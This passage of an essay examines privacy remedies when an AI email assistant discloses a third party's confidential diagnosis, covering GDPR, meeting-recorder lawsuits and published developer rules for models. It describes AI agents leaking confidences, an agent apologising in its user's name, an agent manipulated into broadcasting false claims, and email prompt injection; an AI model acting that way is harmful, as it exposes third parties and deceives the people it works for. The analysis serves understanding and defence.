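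Neither judgment settles Ben's case. Like Lindqvist, he is passing on news about a colleague's health, but to a team rather than the whole internet. A private message to two friends would probably fall within the exemption. A message in a company chat about who will be at work looks much less like household activity, and if Ben writes it as part of his job, his employer may be the controller.

The provider can't claim the exemption, which covers only individuals. According to the GDPR's preamble, the regulation still applies to companies that supply the means for household processing. But a company can present itself as only a processor, as Nest does for its customers' recordings. If Ben were exempt and the provider were only his processor, Ana might have no controller to send a request to. If the provider used her message for its own purposes, such as training a model, it would be a controller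 for that use however it described itself in its policy, and she could send her request about that use to the provider.

Controllers that get someone's data from another source normally have to inform that person within a month at the latest. One exception covers cases where informing people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, and a provider with millions of inboxes would very likely rely on it.

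The UK's Information Commissioner's Office said in an early report on agentic AI, published in January 2026, that organisations remain responsible for data protection when they develop or deploy agents, so a company cannot avoid that responsibility by blaming its software. The report leaves open who is responsible to Ana when a private individual sets up the agent and a company runs it.

A bystander can win in court, as Mary Fairhurst did in *Fairhurst v. Woodard*, a 2021 case cited by Liu and colleagues. An English judge sided with her after her neighbour's Ring devices captured images and sound from her property. But Fairhurst knew about the cameras and who had installed them, and Ana would find it difficult to learn the equivalent facts in her own case. Liu and colleagues also observe that when courts or regulators act, the people who benefit are almost always the device's users.

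### Lawsuits over meeting recorders

A lawsuit over meeting-transcription software is the best current test of non-users' rights in the United States. Gizmodo reports in *Otter.ai Sued for Allegedly Recording Work Calls Without Consent* that Justin Brewer had no account with Otter.ai, a transcription company, when he joined a Zoom call on which its Notetaker was running. He sued, alleging that Otter recorded conversations without every participant's consent and used them to train its AI. According to LAist, Otter's policy describes getting "explicit permission" for training from its users, which leaves out people like Brewer.

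In August 2026 a federal judge in California, Eumi Lee, let the main claims against Otter.ai continue. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) lists claims under California and federal wiretapping laws and Illinois's biometric data law, which here concerns voices. The judge dismissed a claim of unauthorised computer access and, for several plaintiffs, a claim that depended on a reasonable expectation of privacy, as Mealey's reports in *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a violation, so the ruling does not establish that Otter broke the law. Dinzeo (2026), in *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law*, describes the case as in its infancy.

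Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola class action means for companies*, which discusses a similar suit against another note-taker, identifies the main legal question as whether the transcription service is a third-party eavesdropper or merely a tool of the user who consented. It is similarly unclear whether Ben has disclosed anything by connecting his assistant. One answer from the California courts depends on what the company can do with the data. Holland & Knight (2026) describes a ruling on Invoca, a company that analyses phone calls, in which the court found it sufficient that Invoca allegedly could use the data for its own purposes and did so. This test is sensible because a company that can exploit a conversation for itself is no longer merely the user's tool.

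Courts elsewhere have been less receptive. In January 2026 a federal court in Illinois dismissed a wiretapping claim against the phone platform RingCentral and its customer Heartland Dental. The complaint relied on federal law alone, which generally allows recording if one participant consents. California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, so a participant's protection may depend on where the people on the call are.

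Consent to being recorded in a meeting can also be nominal, like a nanny's. An employee who sees a notice that software is recording could object, but might have to do so in front of the manager who turned it on.

These cases would be of limited use to Ana. Wiretapping law concerns interception while people are communicating, but Ben's assistant may read a message that has been in his inbox for weeks. If the provider trained on that inbox, other claims might fit better. ZwillGen's *First major AI meeting assistant lawsuit* (2026) suggests that the theories in the Otter case could extend to other consumer products that collect data and train AI on it. But such a claim would address the company's use of her message and wouldn't help with the seven colleagues who now know.

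### What developers ask of their models

Developers also publish rules for how their models should treat people other than the user. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Claude acts on the instructions of its "principals" but should still consider the interests and wellbeing of everyone else. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing them. Anthropic also asks Claude not to harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf, and to responsibly handle the information it has access to. When ethics and helpfulness conflict, Claude should generally put ethics first.

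Under these rules, Ana's interests count, but she has no authority to instruct the assistant. The constitution covers an almost identical case, in which a user shares an e-mail that contains instructions. Claude should not simply follow them, but should take into account that they are there. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, had a similar rule. By default, instructions in attachments, quoted text or tool results carry no authority, and the model should treat them as information.

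Both companies have a good reason for this. If an agent obeyed any sentence in an inbox, an attacker could hijack it by e-mailing it a command. But the rule puts "don't tell the others at work" in the same class as an attacker's "forward me the passwords". The model should treat them very differently when it weighs them, because the first is a condition under which Ben accepted the information, while the second is an attempt to take control of his account. A developer could state this distinction explicitly, with a confidant's promise as a worked example, and still give outsiders no power to command the agent.

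The Model Spec's privacy rules also restrict answers to requests for private or sensitive information about people. They mainly protect against someone trying to find things out. Ben already knows about Ana's illness, so his request raises a different problem, that of passing the information on.

Published principles don't guarantee that a model will follow them, and agents from both companies leaked information in tests. The principles also cover only what a model should do, so they are of little use to Ana after a model has broken them. A complaints process for people without an account would have to come from the company.

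### What a remedy can restore

By the time Ana needs a remedy, preventing the disclosure is no longer possible, and each option gives back something different.

| Remedy | What Ana might regain | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| General notice that Ben uses an assistant | The choice to phone him next time, or to say nothing | Ben has to tell everyone who writes to him, and people may stop noticing |
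| Notice after the disclosure | Time to decide what to say before colleagues approach her | The notice can expose the secret again |
| Opt-out | Some control over her future messages | Providers need a way to recognise her, so she has to give details to companies she wanted to avoid |
| Deletion | Fewer copies that could leak later | Ben may lose his own correspondence, and Ana may lose evidence |
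| Apology | Possibly her trust in Ben | Very little, if he makes it himself |
| Liability | Compensation, and a reason for others to take more care | Time, money and often publicity |

A general notice is the least risky kind because it reveals nothing about any particular person. But it comes too late for the first message, and someone who badly needs a lift to the hospital may not feel free to confide in someone else.

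#### Notices that reveal the secret

A notice about a particular disclosure has to describe it, which creates a new disclosure. An alert reading "Ben's assistant shared health information about you" could appear on a screen that Ana shares with her family. A correction sent to the team would be worse, because "Please disregard the message about Ana's treatment" would confirm the news to people who had doubted it and reveal it to people who hadn't read the first message.

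Notifying people that an assistant has processed information about them can also betray the person who shared it. Suppose a friend writes to Ben that her husband hits her and that she plans to leave. Much of that message is about the husband, so he is a data subject too. Automatic notice would warn him, and so would letting him see the information. The GDPR accordingly limits the right to a copy of one's data where it would harm other people's rights. CPM is a better guide to this case than a rule of informing everyone concerned, because applying it means asking who confided the information and on what condition. It still can't settle every such case, since Sam's friends could have used the same argument to justify hiding the affair.

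Software is therefore badly suited to sending these notices on its own. It should immediately and privately tell Ben exactly what it wrote, when and to whom, and let him tell Ana, because he knows whether to phone her or wait until she is alone.

#### Deletion, apology and liability

Deletion works best on copies that nobody has used yet. He et al. recommend that smart-home systems automatically delete or thoroughly anonymise a worker's data when the job ends, which would have helped the nanny's predecessor. Even an agent's own user has imperfect options. Sataua reports that people using OpenAI's "dots", a set of always-on agents, can turn off memory sharing with ChatGPT, but this doesn't automatically delete what the agent has already received. Ebrahim Bagheri, an information scientist at the University of Toronto, told her that there is "no taking back" data an agent has seen.

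Once colleagues know Ana's diagnosis, the disclosure certainly can't be undone. Chen et al. summarise a case in which an impersonator got an agent to broadcast false claims about someone. The victim of a false claim can at least ask for a correction, but Ana's diagnosis is true, so a correction would have to be a lie. She might also want to keep evidence of the disclosure for a while, so an assistant should be able to delete her diagnosis from its memory while keeping a record that it sent a message about her.

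Muse's apology to the buyer is a poor model for apologising to Ana. It went out in Robb's name, so the buyer could easily have thought that Robb wrote it. That does little harm when the apology is for a missed keyboard sale. But if Ben's assistant wrote to Ana in his name that he was terribly sorry, she would believe that he knew what had happened and regretted it, when he might not have seen either message. Her response depends largely on his intentions, and the assistant would be giving her made-up evidence of them. Ben has to apologise himself, and he should say what the assistant did so that Ana can ask him to change its settings.

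Liability is the only one of these remedies that doesn't depend on Ben's goodwill. It can also give a provider a reason to protect people who will never be its customers. But a lawsuit is a poor option for Ana herself, because it could put her diagnosis into court papers over a message that seven people read. Group actions like the one against Otter spread that burden across many people, and regulators can act without a victim coming forward, so most of the pressure on providers should come from group actions and regulators.

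A phone call from Ben on Thursday evening would probably restore more for Ana than any other remedy. She could then decide whether to say something to the team herself, ask one colleague to stop the talk, or stay away from the office on Monday. The call would mean an uncomfortable ten minutes for Ben, and he can make it only if he knows what the assistant sent.
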